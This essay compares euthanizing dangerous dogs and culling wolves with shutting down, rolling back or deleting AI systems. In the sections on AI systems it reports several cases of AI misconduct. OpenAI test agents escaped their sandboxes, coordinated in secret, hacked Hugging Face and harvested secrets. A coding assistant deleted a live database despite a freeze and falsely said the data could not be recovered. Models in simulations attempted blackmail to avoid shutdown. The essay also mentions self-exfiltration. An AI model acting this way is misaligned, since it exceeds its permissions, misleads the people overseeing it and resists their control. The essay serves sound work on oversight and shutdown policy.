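# Removing Dangerous AI Systems Compared with Euthanizing Dangerous Animals

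## What it means to remove a dangerous animal or a dangerous AI system

Removal is any measure that ends an individual animal's or AI system's ability to do further harm. This usually means killing or permanently confining an animal, and stopping an AI system or withdrawing it from use. People who keep dogs, livestock or captive wild animals treat removal as a last resort, and having that option is part of why they can live fairly safely near animals capable of killing them. Whether removal would also help people live safely with AI systems depends on what it involves in each case. Dogs are the easier case to start with because the law spells out the steps.

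### From a bite to a destruction order

In 2016 a dog named Wally broke free of his tether in upstate New York, ran into a neighbouring yard and bit a three-year-old girl. He kept biting after her mother picked her up, until his owner restrained him. The worst wound needed surgery and about 30 stitches. The case is on record because the owner fought it through two appeals, the second decided by the New York Appellate Division in *Matter of Workman v. Dumouchel* (2019).

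The girl's parents went to court three days after the attack. They used a procedure set out in the New York State Senate's *Dangerous dogs* (2024), a section of the state's Agriculture and Markets Law. Anyone who witnesses an attack may complain to a dog control officer, or under oath to a local judge. A judge who finds probable cause orders an officer to seize and hold the dog, and must hear the case within five days. At the hearing, the complainant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the dog is dangerous. A dog that was in pain, or was defending its owner or its young, is not legally dangerous.

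Nobody disputed that Wally had bitten the girl or that he was dangerous. The hearing opened fifteen days after the bite, and the judge adjourned it for thirteen days so that the owner could find a lawyer. The lawyer offered a settlement in which the owner would have Wally neutered and trained, build a fence that the neighbours accepted, and keep the dog out of the neighbourhood in the meantime. The judge did not believe training would work, rejected the offer, and in October 2016 ordered that Wally be killed. An appeal automatically suspends such an order, and the last appeal failed in August 2019.

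The appeal judges argued about whether the girl's scars amounted to "serious physical injury". This mattered because a New York judge can order a dangerous dog killed or permanently confined only if there is an aggravating circumstance, such as an unjustified attack that seriously injured or killed a person. After any finding of dangerousness, the judge must order neutering and a microchip, plus at least one further measure, which can be expert assessment and training, secure confinement, a leash or a muzzle in public, or liability insurance. Justice Troutman, dissenting, found the evidence of lasting injury too thin and described euthanasia as a last resort for protecting the public, "not a form of retributive justice". Her account of the purpose seems right, but the test serves that purpose somewhat poorly, because how badly a dog hurt somebody last time is at best a rough guide to whether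 it will bite again.

Behavioural euthanasia is the killing of a physically healthy animal because its behaviour is dangerous or unmanageable. In Marion, Massachusetts, the select board ordered the death of Stella, a 130-pound mastiff that had injured another dog in May 2022. Her owners appealed, a plan to have her adopted failed, and she was euthanized by mid-August, as Sippican Week reported in *Dangerous dog euthanized following court appeal* (2022).

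Laws differ on when a dangerous dog must be killed. *State Dangerous Dog Laws* (Walden and Lenard, 2019) counts 42 American states with dangerous dog statutes. In Virginia, New Jersey and Louisiana, every dog that a court finds "vicious" must be killed once the owner has had a chance to appeal; elsewhere the judge often has a choice. For example, after a dog bit a woman in January 2024 and severely injured her arm, a Los Angeles court agreed with the City of Burbank that the dog was vicious but imposed strict conditions on keeping it instead of having it killed. Multnomah County, Oregon, has a graded scheme, described in its Animal Services department's *Dangerous and Potentially Dangerous Dogs*. Level 1 is for a loose dog behaving aggressively, level 4 is for one that may have bitten a person or killed another animal, and a separate "dangerous" class is above them. Owners of dogs in the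 numbered levels can apply to have the label lifted after one or two years without incident. The county calls the scheme very successful but gives no figures. In England and Wales, killing is the default in some cases under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. According to the Sentencing Council's *Destruction and contingent destruction order*, a court that convicts an owner over a dog that was out of control and injured someone must order the dog's destruction unless satisfied that it is no danger to public safety.

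A fuller example is *The Animal Control Officer (CSRD) v. Burger* (2025), a case in the Provincial Court of British Columbia. In June 2024 a large mastiff cross named Luna jumped a damaged fence and bit a 75-year-old cyclist on the face and hand. Two days later she bit a walker. Animal control officers visited and warned the owner, who admitted that the fence had holes and showed them shock collars that had no visible effect on his dogs. In October Luna pulled another cyclist off her bicycle by the wrist. Officers seized Luna a week later and kept her in a pound for the fourteen months until judgment.

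Rebecca Ledger, an expert on aggressive dogs who assisted the court, set out three possible outcomes: return Luna under a sound management plan, rehome her with a responsible owner, or kill her. No new owner came forward. Luna's owners proposed keeping her in a converted horse arena with an electric fence, with shock collars as a backup, but Ledger said such devices often fail and can make a dog more aggressive. Judge Leven held that the owners should have had adequate precautions in place before the hearing and that he had no power to return Luna on conditions. In December 2025 he ordered her euthanized.

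### What killing the animal achieves

Killing a dog stops it from doing more harm and from having more offspring. Some laws aim to prevent offspring without killing the animal. In New York, a judge must order neutering even for a dangerous dog that goes home to its owner, and Walden and Lenard report that South Carolina makes it a felony to breed a known dangerous animal. Luna was already neutered, so her death could only prevent further harm. Farmers and breeders have often wanted to prevent offspring as well. Culling means killing selected animals either to protect people and stock or to keep a trait out of the breeding population.

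Neither effect changes the surroundings in which the animal became dangerous. Ledger told the court that Luna's household included other dogs keen to threaten passers-by, and that dogs living together raise one another's arousal. After officers took Luna away, another of the family's dogs, Dexter, escaped. Removing Luna guaranteed that Luna would bite nobody else on that road, but it did not mend the fence. How much removal reduces attacks overall is a separate question that needs evidence.

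### What an AI system consists of

A modern AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent that writes code and operates other software, is made of parts that can exist separately. The most basic part is the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The weights are stored in files that do nothing until somebody runs them, which anyone with the files and suitable hardware can do. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at different points in a model's training or release history.

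To use the model, an operator starts an instance, a running copy with its own task and context (the text and data it is working from). Many instances can run at once from the same weights, and stopping one leaves the others running. An instance by itself only produces output. It affects the world through software that turns the output into commands, and through the accounts and permissions people have given it.

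"Removing" an AI system could reasonably mean any of several actions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on how to tell AI agents apart, cites a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to freeze all changes. The assistant then wrongly claimed that nobody could recover the data. To remove the system responsible, the company could have ended the session, but that would have stopped only one instance, which may already have finished its work. It could have cancelled the assistant's access to the database, which would have prevented a repeat there but not at another customer. The vendor could have withdrawn the product while the underlying model continued to run in other products. Deleting the weights would have gone further, but only for the copies that the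 deleter controlled, and an older checkpoint with the same fault might still have been in storage.

Arbel and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask whether Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is trying to align the base model, each adapted version, or each conversation with human values. They want the law to deter AI agents by penalising them directly, and a penalty deters only if it falls on whatever has the goals. They compare the problem to identical twins, one of whom always takes the blame for both. If the other twin does not care about her sister, punishment will never change her behaviour.

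People euthanize a dangerous dog to prevent another attack, not to deter other dogs. Similarly, an engineer who wants to prevent an AI system from repeating a harmful act doesn't need to settle whether the system is an agent, as long as the engineer knows which stored files and running processes could produce the act again. The system's goals do matter if its instances cooperate. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all the instances of a model are working towards one end, closing a single conversation hardly counts as shutting the agent down.

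Developers and operators can act on different parts of a dangerous AI system. *Shutdown* means stopping running instances and cutting off the computers, accounts and permissions they use. *Rollback* replaces the model in service with an earlier checkpoint. *Retraining* means training the model further to try to change the dangerous behaviour. It keeps the model, so it is an alternative to removal, much as obedience training is for a dog. *Deprecation* means announcing that a model will be withdrawn from service and then withdrawing it, though the developer may keep the weights. *Deletion* destroys the stored weights.

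| Done to an animal | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | Shutdown of every instance, then deletion of the weights | A dog has one life to end. Deletion reaches only the copies that the deleter controls, and shutdown without deletion leaves a model that anyone holding the weights can restart. |
| Confinement, leash or muzzle | Shutdown with the weights kept, or tighter limits on accounts and tools | A fence holds the whole dog. A limit on one instance does not bind another instance of the same model elsewhere. |
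| Training | Retraining | Training alters the only dog there is. Retraining produces new weights, and the old ones remain until somebody deletes them. |
| Neutering or a ban on breeding | Deprecation, with no new models built from the old one | A dog has to be present to breed. Anyone with a copy of the weights can adapt them into a new model. |
| No equivalent | Rollback | Nobody can return a dog to the state it was in before it first bit. |

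### When removal works

Most dogs never face a hearing, because breeding and training have already made them tolerable to live with. A proposal in moral philosophy would treat AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human values, as a similar kind of domestication. A dog can learn not to bite the postman without understanding why biting is wrong. On this view, an AI agent can likewise learn to follow human rules but cannot reflect on them or help revise them, so people should stop trying to build machines that are moral in the human sense. They should instead train agents for particular roles and take responsibility for them, as owners do for their dogs. Arbel and colleagues disagree about responsibility, because they expect that human liability alone would fail to deter many harms by AI agents. The domestication proposal also assumes that bans can be enforced, since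 it would have people ban or phase out some AI agents for the same reason that society bars animals their keepers cannot make safe.

A dangerous dog can usually be removed because five conditions hold: it has one body, people can identify and find it, its keeper is stronger than it is, it cannot copy itself, and the harm it has already done is bounded. These conditions are so ordinary that the dog cases barely mention them. They are inferred from those cases and are not part of any statute.

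Luna had only one body, so holding her was enough to protect the public from her. She could not bite cyclists on Salmon River Road during the more than a year that the court took to reach a decision. An AI model, by contrast, can be running in several data centres while its developer investigates what one instance did.

Even with dogs, it can be hard to identify which animal attacked. Four dogs were behind the fence on the day of Luna's last attack, and the victim's evidence about which one had bitten her was confused until the trial clarified it. New York's compulsory microchip helps identify a dog if it attacks again. Authorities may also be unable to find the animal. A Scottish court ordered the destruction of a Pharaoh hound that had attacked a pensioner and her terrier, but the hound went missing before it could be destroyed, according to The Press and Journal's *Appeal over destruction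 order for ‘missing’ dog that attacked pensioner rejected*. With AI agents, there may be nothing left to find. In the imagined case that opens the article by Arbel and colleagues, some of the agents involved in a network intrusion had ceased to exist months before investigators arrived.

The strength to resist removal includes understanding the situation. A passer-by with a baseball bat drove Luna off, and once she was in the pound, she did not know that a court was deciding whether she would live. Any resistance came from people, and her owner had told the officers that the family would leave before anyone impounded their dogs. Arbel and colleagues cite simulations in which some AI models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, which no dog could do. Those simulations were contrived to set the AI system's goals in conflict.

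Dogs reproduce slowly, need a mate, and pass on their temperament unreliably, and routine surgery stops them from reproducing. Copying a model means copying its files, and the copy behaves like the original. A person can make a copy, and in principle so can the model, if it gains the necessary access. Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights to computers that its developer does not control.

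The whole legal procedure relies on a limit to the harm an animal can do, because in most cases it begins only after somebody has been hurt. New York judges generally cannot order a dog's death until it has caused a serious injury. A town can accept that rule because even the worst attack, one that kills a child, harms very few people and leaves the officers, the court and the vet able to deal with the dog afterwards. An AI system with access to many organisations' networks at once has no such natural limit on the harm it can do before anyone responds.

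## How well removal works on dogs and wolves

Killing a dog ends that dog's attacks, but it is harder to say how much harm an animal does before people remove it and how soon another animal does the same thing in the same place. Research on pet dogs is mostly about the first question, and research on wolves is mostly about the second.

### How long owners wait

For *Factors associated with behavioral euthanasia in pet dogs* (2024), Hitchcock, Workman and colleagues surveyed American owners who had had a pet dog euthanized for its behaviour since the start of 2017. They recruited mainly through social media groups about behavioural euthanasia, dog behaviour or dog ownership, and also wrote to veterinary behaviourists and trainers. Of 800 eligible owners, 575 finished the questionnaire.

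Aggression toward people was the main reason for 57.4% of the owners and one of the top three reasons for 78.6%. Asked whether a particular incident had led to the decision, 77.9% of owners cited a final incident, 5.8% cited a single incident, and 16.3% said no specific incident had decided it.

Of the dogs that were aggressive toward people, 77.5% (369 dogs) had broken someone's skin at least once before they died. These biters had a median of three skin-breaking bites each. Only 22.8% had bitten once, while 36.9% had bitten at least four times and 12.7% at least ten times. For 37.6% of the biters, the worst bite was in the most severe class, which covers large or multiple tears, nine or more punctures, crushing injuries and broken bones. The problem behaviour had begun at least a year before the dog's death in 60.4% of cases, and less than a month before in only 5.9%.

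Removal came late in these households, although about 42% of owners said they could predict their dog's aggression toward people always or most of the time. Hitchcock and colleagues interpret the long delays as a sign that owners weigh the decision carefully. That is probably right, but most of the dogs that bit did so more than once, and euthanizing them sooner would have prevented the later bites.

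The survey cannot show how many bites euthanasia prevented, because it covered only dogs that had been euthanized. Many other dogs may have bitten three people, stayed with their owners and never bitten again, and without them for comparison, nobody can work out what the euthanized dogs would have done. The percentages may not hold for American owners in general either, because the researchers used a convenience sample, made up of willing owners they could reach. Of the owners who gave their details, 94.5% were women, and owners who had a dog killed promptly after one bite seem less likely to join an online group on the subject than those who agonised for two years. Hitchcock and colleagues suggest that future work compare euthanized dogs with matched dogs that had the same problems and lived. They propose this to study the non-behavioural reasons for the decision, but following the surviving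 dogs over time could also show how often such dogs bite again.

### Restricting dogs instead of killing them

One American county did track dogs that had bitten someone and were not put down. After a pit bull killed a five-year-old boy in Portland, Oregon, in 1986, Multnomah County asked a task force of vets, health officials, dog clubs and animal-control officials to recommend tougher rules, which led to the county's graded scheme for dangerous dogs. Lockwood (1992) reported in *Dangerous Dogs Revisited*, an article for the Humane Society of the United States, that 25% of biting dogs bit someone else within a year before the new rules, compared with 7% under them.

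The programme mostly restricted how owners could keep dangerous dogs, so its results are not evidence that removing the dogs works. Janis Bradley's policy paper *Dog Bites* (2014), which cites the county's 1991 study, describes restrictions on dogs that had injured people or had menaced them while running loose. If the figures are right, these restrictions prevented most of the repeat bites that killing the dogs would have prevented.

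The programme also involved killing some dogs. Animal People's *Bad dogs or bad dog laws?* (1995) quoted the county's animal control director, Dave Flagler, as saying that the ordinance required dogs to be killed for some behaviours. A dog the county killed would count as one that did not bite again. This probably had little effect on the 7% figure if the county killed only dogs in its most serious class. According to Willamette Week's *Dead Dog Walking*, the county reserves that class for dogs that seriously injure or kill a person.

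The comparison also covers only one county before and after a law, with no similar county as a control. The boy's death could have made owners more careful even without the law. The figures also came from an agency that stood to benefit from good results. Its director, Mike Oswald, told Lockwood that showing the programme worked had helped reverse a threatened 75% budget cut.

Total bites in the county fell by about 8% from 1987, much less than repeat bites, because a measure applied only after a dog's first bite can't prevent that bite. Suppose 100 dogs each bite someone for the first time. If 25 of them each bite one more person, there are 125 bites in all. If only 7 do, there are 107, or about 14% fewer. Killing all 100 dogs right after their first bites would still leave 100 bites, 20% fewer than 125. Predicting which dogs will bite is a separate problem.

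Restrictions also depend on owners following them. *Factors regarding the dog owner's household situation, antisocial behaviours, animal views and animal treatment*, a study of dogs that authorities had confiscated after biting, reports that in recent years nearly a quarter of the cases involved a dog already under an order to wear a leash or muzzle. The study can't show what share of all such orders fail, because dogs whose owners obeyed and that never bit again would not have been in the sample. Multnomah County's *Dangerous dog Bubbie impounded by patrolling Animal Control Officer in Southeast Portland* describes another failure, involving a pit bull mix that the county had declared dangerous after a mauling and an earlier attack. An officer on patrol came across the dog out with his owner and called the police to carry out a warrant before impounding him.

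Some governments have tried to remove whole breeds instead of individual dogs with a record. Janis Bradley reports that bites did not decline after breed rules took effect in the United Kingdom or in Aragon, Spain, and that the Netherlands repealed a 15-year pit bull ban because it had not reduced bites. She works for the National Canine Research Council, which helped pay for her paper, and she argues against breed laws throughout. But Lockwood's older figures support the same conclusion. Pit bulls and their mixes made up 82% of the dogs involved in fatal attacks in the United States in 1987 and under 10% in 1991. Yet 13 fatal attacks occurred in 1991, only one fewer than in 1986, and huskies, chows and rottweilers accounted for more of them than before. Breed labels in such records are often unreliable, and with only a dozen or two deaths a year, trends are hard to infer. Still, Lockwood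 plausibly suggests that people kept wanting dogs for protection, breeders kept ignoring temperament, and other breeds met the demand.

### Wolf packs in the northern Rockies

Wolves allow a more direct test of replacement, because once a pack is gone, another can move into its territory. Bradley, Robinson and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Wolf Removal on Livestock Depredation Recurrence and Wolf Recovery*, compiled records of every confirmed attack on livestock by a known wolf pack in Montana, Idaho and Wyoming from 1989 to 2008. The records covered 967 attacks by 156 packs, with 228 on sheep and the rest on cattle and a few other animals. Investigators linked attacks to packs by tracking radio collars, documenting wolves that returned to the site, or both.

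After each attack, officials removed none of the pack, part of it, or all of it. Removal nearly always meant killing, though officials moved some wolves elsewhere in the early years, and in a few cases the last members of a pack left of their own accord. "No removal" covers cases where officials chose to do nothing and cases where they tried to kill wolves and failed.

| Response to an attack | Number of attacks | Median days to the next attack | Hazard ratio, compared with no removal |
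|---|---|---|---|
| No wolves removed | 593 | 19 | 1 (baseline) |
| Part of the pack removed | 326 | 64 | 0.71 |
| Whole pack removed | 48 | 730 | 0.21 |

Bradley and colleagues measured recurrence by territory for this comparison because a pack that no longer exists cannot attack again. The 730 days run from the old pack's last attack to the first attack by the pack that took over its territory.

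The hazard ratios come from a recurrent-event model, a kind of survival analysis for things that can happen more than once. It measures the number of days from each attack to the next. If there had been no new attack by the time monitoring stopped or the study ended in 2010, the model still uses the interval, counting it as at least as long as the time observed. The model compares territories only with others that have had the same number of attacks, so it does not mix habitual trouble spots with places that have had one attack. Bradley and colleagues cut off follow-up at 1,850 days, about five years.

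In a simplified form, the rate of new attacks *t* days after the *k*-th attack is

h(t) = h₀ₖ(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀ₖ(t) is the rate without removal, x is 1 if people removed wolves and 0 if they did not, and β is estimated from the data. The hazard ratio is e^β. A ratio of 0.21 means that, if the next attack has not yet happened, the chance of one on any given day is about a fifth of what it would be without removal. Bradley and colleagues report this 79% reduction for removing whole packs, and a 29% reduction for partial removal.

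The medians differ by much more than this because attacks bunch together. The median time to the next attack was 730 days after the whole pack was removed, about 38 times as long as the 19 days when no wolves were removed. Without removal, the average gap was 115 days because some gaps were very long. The first few weeks are therefore the most dangerous, and a territory that gets through them without an attack, as most did after the whole pack was removed, is likely to stay quiet for a long time.

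### Why taking a few wolves did little

Partial removal delayed the next attack by a median of only 45 days compared with doing nothing, and even that delay depended on how quickly officials acted. When they killed wolves more than 7 days after an attack, the hazard ratio compared with no removal was 0.86, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 14 days it was 0.99, which is almost no difference.

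The best predictor of another attack was the number of wolves left in the pack. Each extra survivor raised the rate of new attacks by about 7%, so the rate for a pack left with eight wolves would be nearly 40% higher than for one left with three. Partial removals took only 2.2 wolves on average, and Bradley and colleagues warn against assuming that larger removals would have as little effect. They suggest that big packs attack again sooner because they need more food and come across livestock more often.

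Killing a few wolves would work better if officials could tell which ones had attacked livestock, but usually they could not. Wolves learn to hunt livestock, and an entire pack may have learned it. Bradley and colleagues tested whether killing a breeding female helped, since breeders often lead hunts, and found no clear benefit. Their estimate was imprecise (a hazard ratio of 0.64 with a wide margin of error), so a useful effect remains possible. They could not reliably tell adult males from yearlings, but an earlier Minnesota study by Harper and colleagues (2008) had found fewer repeat attacks after the removal of an adult male.

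Removing a whole pack meant finding every wolf in it. Officials usually shot from a helicopter at packs with a radio-collared member, and removing a whole pack was very difficult without both the aircraft and the collar. Trapping and shooting from the ground took longer and killed fewer wolves. In 2010 the federal agency responsible for problem wolves spent about $1.1 million on investigating suspected damage and killing wolves in the region, while compensation programmes paid ranchers about $454,000. Removal needed continuing money and equipment, though it may still have been worth the expense, since losses might have been higher without it. An engineer who has to find every running copy of a dangerous AI model faces a similar task, but has no equivalent of a radio collar to help locate the copies.

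### What the wolf figures leave out

Bradley and colleagues counted only attacks by the same pack or in the same territory. If wolves that escaped a cull, or newcomers drawn to the vacant territory, had attacked sheep in the next valley, those attacks would not have counted against the removal. The figures for the original territory could therefore have improved even if neighbouring farms were worse off.

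Studies of larger areas give some reason to worry. In 2014 Wielgus and Peebles compared yearly totals across the northern Rockies and found that killing more wolves in one year was associated with more attacks on livestock the next, until the killing exceeded 25% of the wolf population. Two earlier regional studies found no benefit from removal. Bradley and colleagues reply that scale matters, and that the number of wolves was growing rapidly throughout. The official minimum count rose from 12 in 1989 to 1,645 in 2008. More wolves would produce more attacks and more removals even if each removal helped the farm where it happened. This is a good answer to the claim that killing wolves causes attacks, but it doesn't rule out that attacks moved to neighbouring farms.

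Officials also did not assign the responses at random. They were cautious when wolves were scarce and removed more whole packs once numbers had passed the recovery goals. Removing a whole pack was also easier where they had a collar to follow and terrain that suited a helicopter. Bradley and colleagues say that livestock density, wild prey and ranching practice could have affected recurrence in some places, but they lacked consistent records of these factors. Territories that lost a whole pack may have differed from the others in ways that affected later attacks.

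Treves and Khorozyan (2025), in *Robust inference and errors in studies of wildlife control*, tested how badly this sort of problem can mislead researchers. They simulated farms' losses to predators before and after a cull, with 50 sites in each study, which let them set the cull's true effect. They added two complications common in the field. Some places are hot spots, with high losses year after year, and people tend to kill more predators where losses have been high. They then checked how often different research designs gave the wrong answer.

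In these simulations, an average of 16% of the apparent effects found by simple correlations between killing and later losses were false. The false share averaged 29% for before-and-after comparisons without random assignment of the cull, and it reached 88% in the worst scenarios. It averaged about 6% for randomised designs. Simple correlations also got the direction of a real effect wrong about 8% of the time, making a helpful cull look harmful or the reverse. Treves and Khorozyan conclude that nobody should base policy on non-randomised studies of predator control, and that doing nothing is better than acting on them.

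Those error rates do not transfer directly to the wolf study. Treves and Khorozyan simulated correlations, while Bradley and colleagues used a survival model that grouped attacks by their order, which partly addresses the hot-spot problem. If officials saved whole-pack removal for the worst territories, the wolf study's comparison would make removal look less effective than it was.

The model may also have been biased in favour of removal. It treated the response as fixed for the whole interval between two attacks, although hunters might need days or weeks to find a pack. If the pack attacked again before they found it, that short interval could be counted as "no removal". Removal would then look more effective than it was, because longer intervals gave hunters more time to act and so were more likely to be counted as removals. The timing results suggest that this was not a large problem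 for partial removals, since the bias should have made late removals look best, and they looked worst. No such check is available for the 48 whole-pack removals.

Randomised trials would settle more than arguments about bias can, but Treves and Khorozyan report that researchers rarely run them on lethal methods. Even a well-funded randomised trial in the United Kingdom, which tested killing badgers to control tuberculosis in cattle, found varied effects that were hard to interpret. By these standards, the Multnomah dog figures are weak evidence because they have no comparison group, and the wolf study is considerably better. It would take a lot of bias to explain a fivefold difference in the rate of attacks, but much less to explain the 29% reduction from partial removal.

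### What happens to the territory afterwards

Even taken at face value, the wolf study shows that removing a pack only delayed further attacks, with a median gap of two years before the next one. The land still suited wolves and still had livestock on it, and research in Alberta found that new wolves filled vacant territories within one to two years. Not every new pack attacks livestock, since only 22% of packs in the northern Rockies did so in an average year from 1987 to 2002. Bradley and colleagues expected territories to refill faster as the wolf population grew, but they found no sign that attacks resumed sooner, though with only 48 cases they could have missed such an effect.

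Changing the conditions can also reduce attacks, sometimes without killing any animals. *Limited evidence on the effectiveness of interventions to reduce livestock predation* (Eklund, López-Bao and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 562 papers on protecting livestock from large carnivores and found only 21 that compared treated and untreated groups well enough to use. In one, Slovenian farmers who kept their sheep in barns at night faced about a quarter of other farmers' risk of wolf attacks on their flocks. Another study dealt with coyotes, which kill lambs partly to feed their pups. Researchers sterilised some packs and left them on their territories, and the risk to lambs fell to 37% of the level around other packs.

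Only four of the 21 papers dealt with removing predators. In one, selectively killing breeding coyotes cut the risk to lambs and ewes to a little over a quarter of what it was elsewhere. In another, hunters killed coyotes indiscriminately before the grazing season, and the risk fell to 37%, but they had to kill more than twice as many coyotes there as in the comparison pastures. The studies differed in location and method, so the gap between these figures may mean little. The results do suggest that killing a few animals can work when people know which ones are responsible, but officials in the Rockies usually didn't know this.

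Removal therefore seems to reduce recurrence best when it takes every animal that carries the behaviour, and the effect should last longer if people also change the conditions that produced the behaviour. The evidence for removing whole packs is reasonably strong within one territory but weak for the surrounding region. The claim about conditions is inferred from separate studies of barns and sterilised coyotes. Bradley and colleagues could not test it because the records of what ranchers had tried, such as fences, scare devices and different ways of keeping stock, were too patchy to use.

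## Shutdown: stopping an AI system that is running

Shutdown does little if it misses some of an AI system's running instances, just as killing part of a wolf pack did little because the survivors could attack again. Officers only had to put Luna, the mastiff cross in British Columbia, in a pound, but an AI developer has to take several steps. People first have to notice the dangerous behaviour, work out which instances are responsible, and decide to act. They then have to stop those instances, revoke their credentials and network access, and make sure that no person or automatic process restarts them. Finally, they have to find anything the instances left running on other computers.

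In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to do all of this after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack had been over for a week by the time OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the tests in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept the agents off the internet, and switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes this as an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the tasks.

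Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

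| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by test agents. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal server. It takes the server offline, replaces it and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
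| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents on the message board stop at the same moment. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
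| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role to the public. |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff have reported all work with the research model's family shut down, and have locked its weights. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint from the same family. |

OpenAI is the only source for the dates of its response. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the response, and OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July. But the dates don't make the company look good, which is some reason to trust them.

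### Noticing the behaviour

A person bitten by a dog knows it at once and can usually identify the dog. Hugging Face at least knew that someone had attacked it, because its monitoring, which uses language models to sort worrying signals from routine ones, detected the intrusion (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

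OpenAI was slower, although the agents were running on its own computers. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over. OpenAI's own timeline supports this. The alert that led to the shutdown came eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, and it was about agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's internal systems, not about Hugging Face.

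Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some earlier signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI has since extended a system that monitors its models' written reasoning and actions. It says this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. That is plausible, but catching an incident in hindsight is easier than catching the next one, which may look different.

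A second incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, searching for answers during an evaluation, accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learnt of this in August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review old training incidents. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The government went 84 days without knowing about the access. OpenAI says the model reached no personal health records.

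Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. For at least six weeks, neither the victim nor the developer had any reason to remove the model for what it had done. A dog that bites someone and runs off may also escape removal for a time, but the victim knows about the bite and can warn the neighbours.

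Looking for such cases afterwards is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day, and using about 7,000 specialised processors, to search some 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. These figures don't show how many incidents remain undiscovered, but they make it hard to treat the Medicare case as an isolated event.

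### Finding the instances responsible

Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its systems but could not stop them, because it did not know who was running them. When it disclosed the attack, it was still unsure whether the attacker had used a company's hosted model or one downloaded from the internet. OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not know that it needed to. The two companies connected their cases on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

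New York's compulsory microchips link dogs to their owners, which makes it easier to find the person responsible. Hugging Face had no equivalent way to find out whom to call.

OpenAI also had to decide how many instances to stop. The attackers were mixed in with thousands of other agents doing the same tests, much as the wolves that had killed livestock were mixed in with the rest of the pack. This hardly mattered at the height of the attack, because over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board took part. OpenAI stopped the whole evaluation instead of trying to pick out the attackers. It could do this more easily than the officials in the Rockies, who had to track down every wolf. Nobody outside the company depended on the test agents, so stopping all of them did little harm.

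The same approach would have been much harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol as a whole, because some copies had taken part in the attack while others were serving customers. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect the availability of its products, and notes that the customers' versions run with safeguards that the test versions lacked. This is a reasonable ground for treating the versions differently, but it assumes that the safeguards would have prevented the behaviour.

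### Deciding to stop them

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a server as an improvised message board. But the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required, and the agents continued until they overloaded the server on 4 July.

Officers similarly seized Luna only after her third attack. In both cases, the people in charge knew about the behaviour and treated it as something to manage. The figures from Multnomah County suggest that this is often the right decision with a dog. There is less reason to wait with a test run of AI agents, because the developer can stop it in minutes and repeat it later with some extra time and computing power.

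OpenAI has since made pausing the default. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find concerning activity. If the teams it alerts cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds. The pause rule resembles New York's rule for dangerous dogs, under which officers seize the dog first and a judge hears the evidence within five days. OpenAI's agents went from running their first commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

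### Stopping them and keeping them stopped

On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stopped run. In that time, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store that OpenAI uses to protect its systems, and one agent created a new administrator account. Luna's case could take fourteen months because she was in a pound the whole time. An AI developer that investigates before stopping the agents can't take that long, because the agents are still running.

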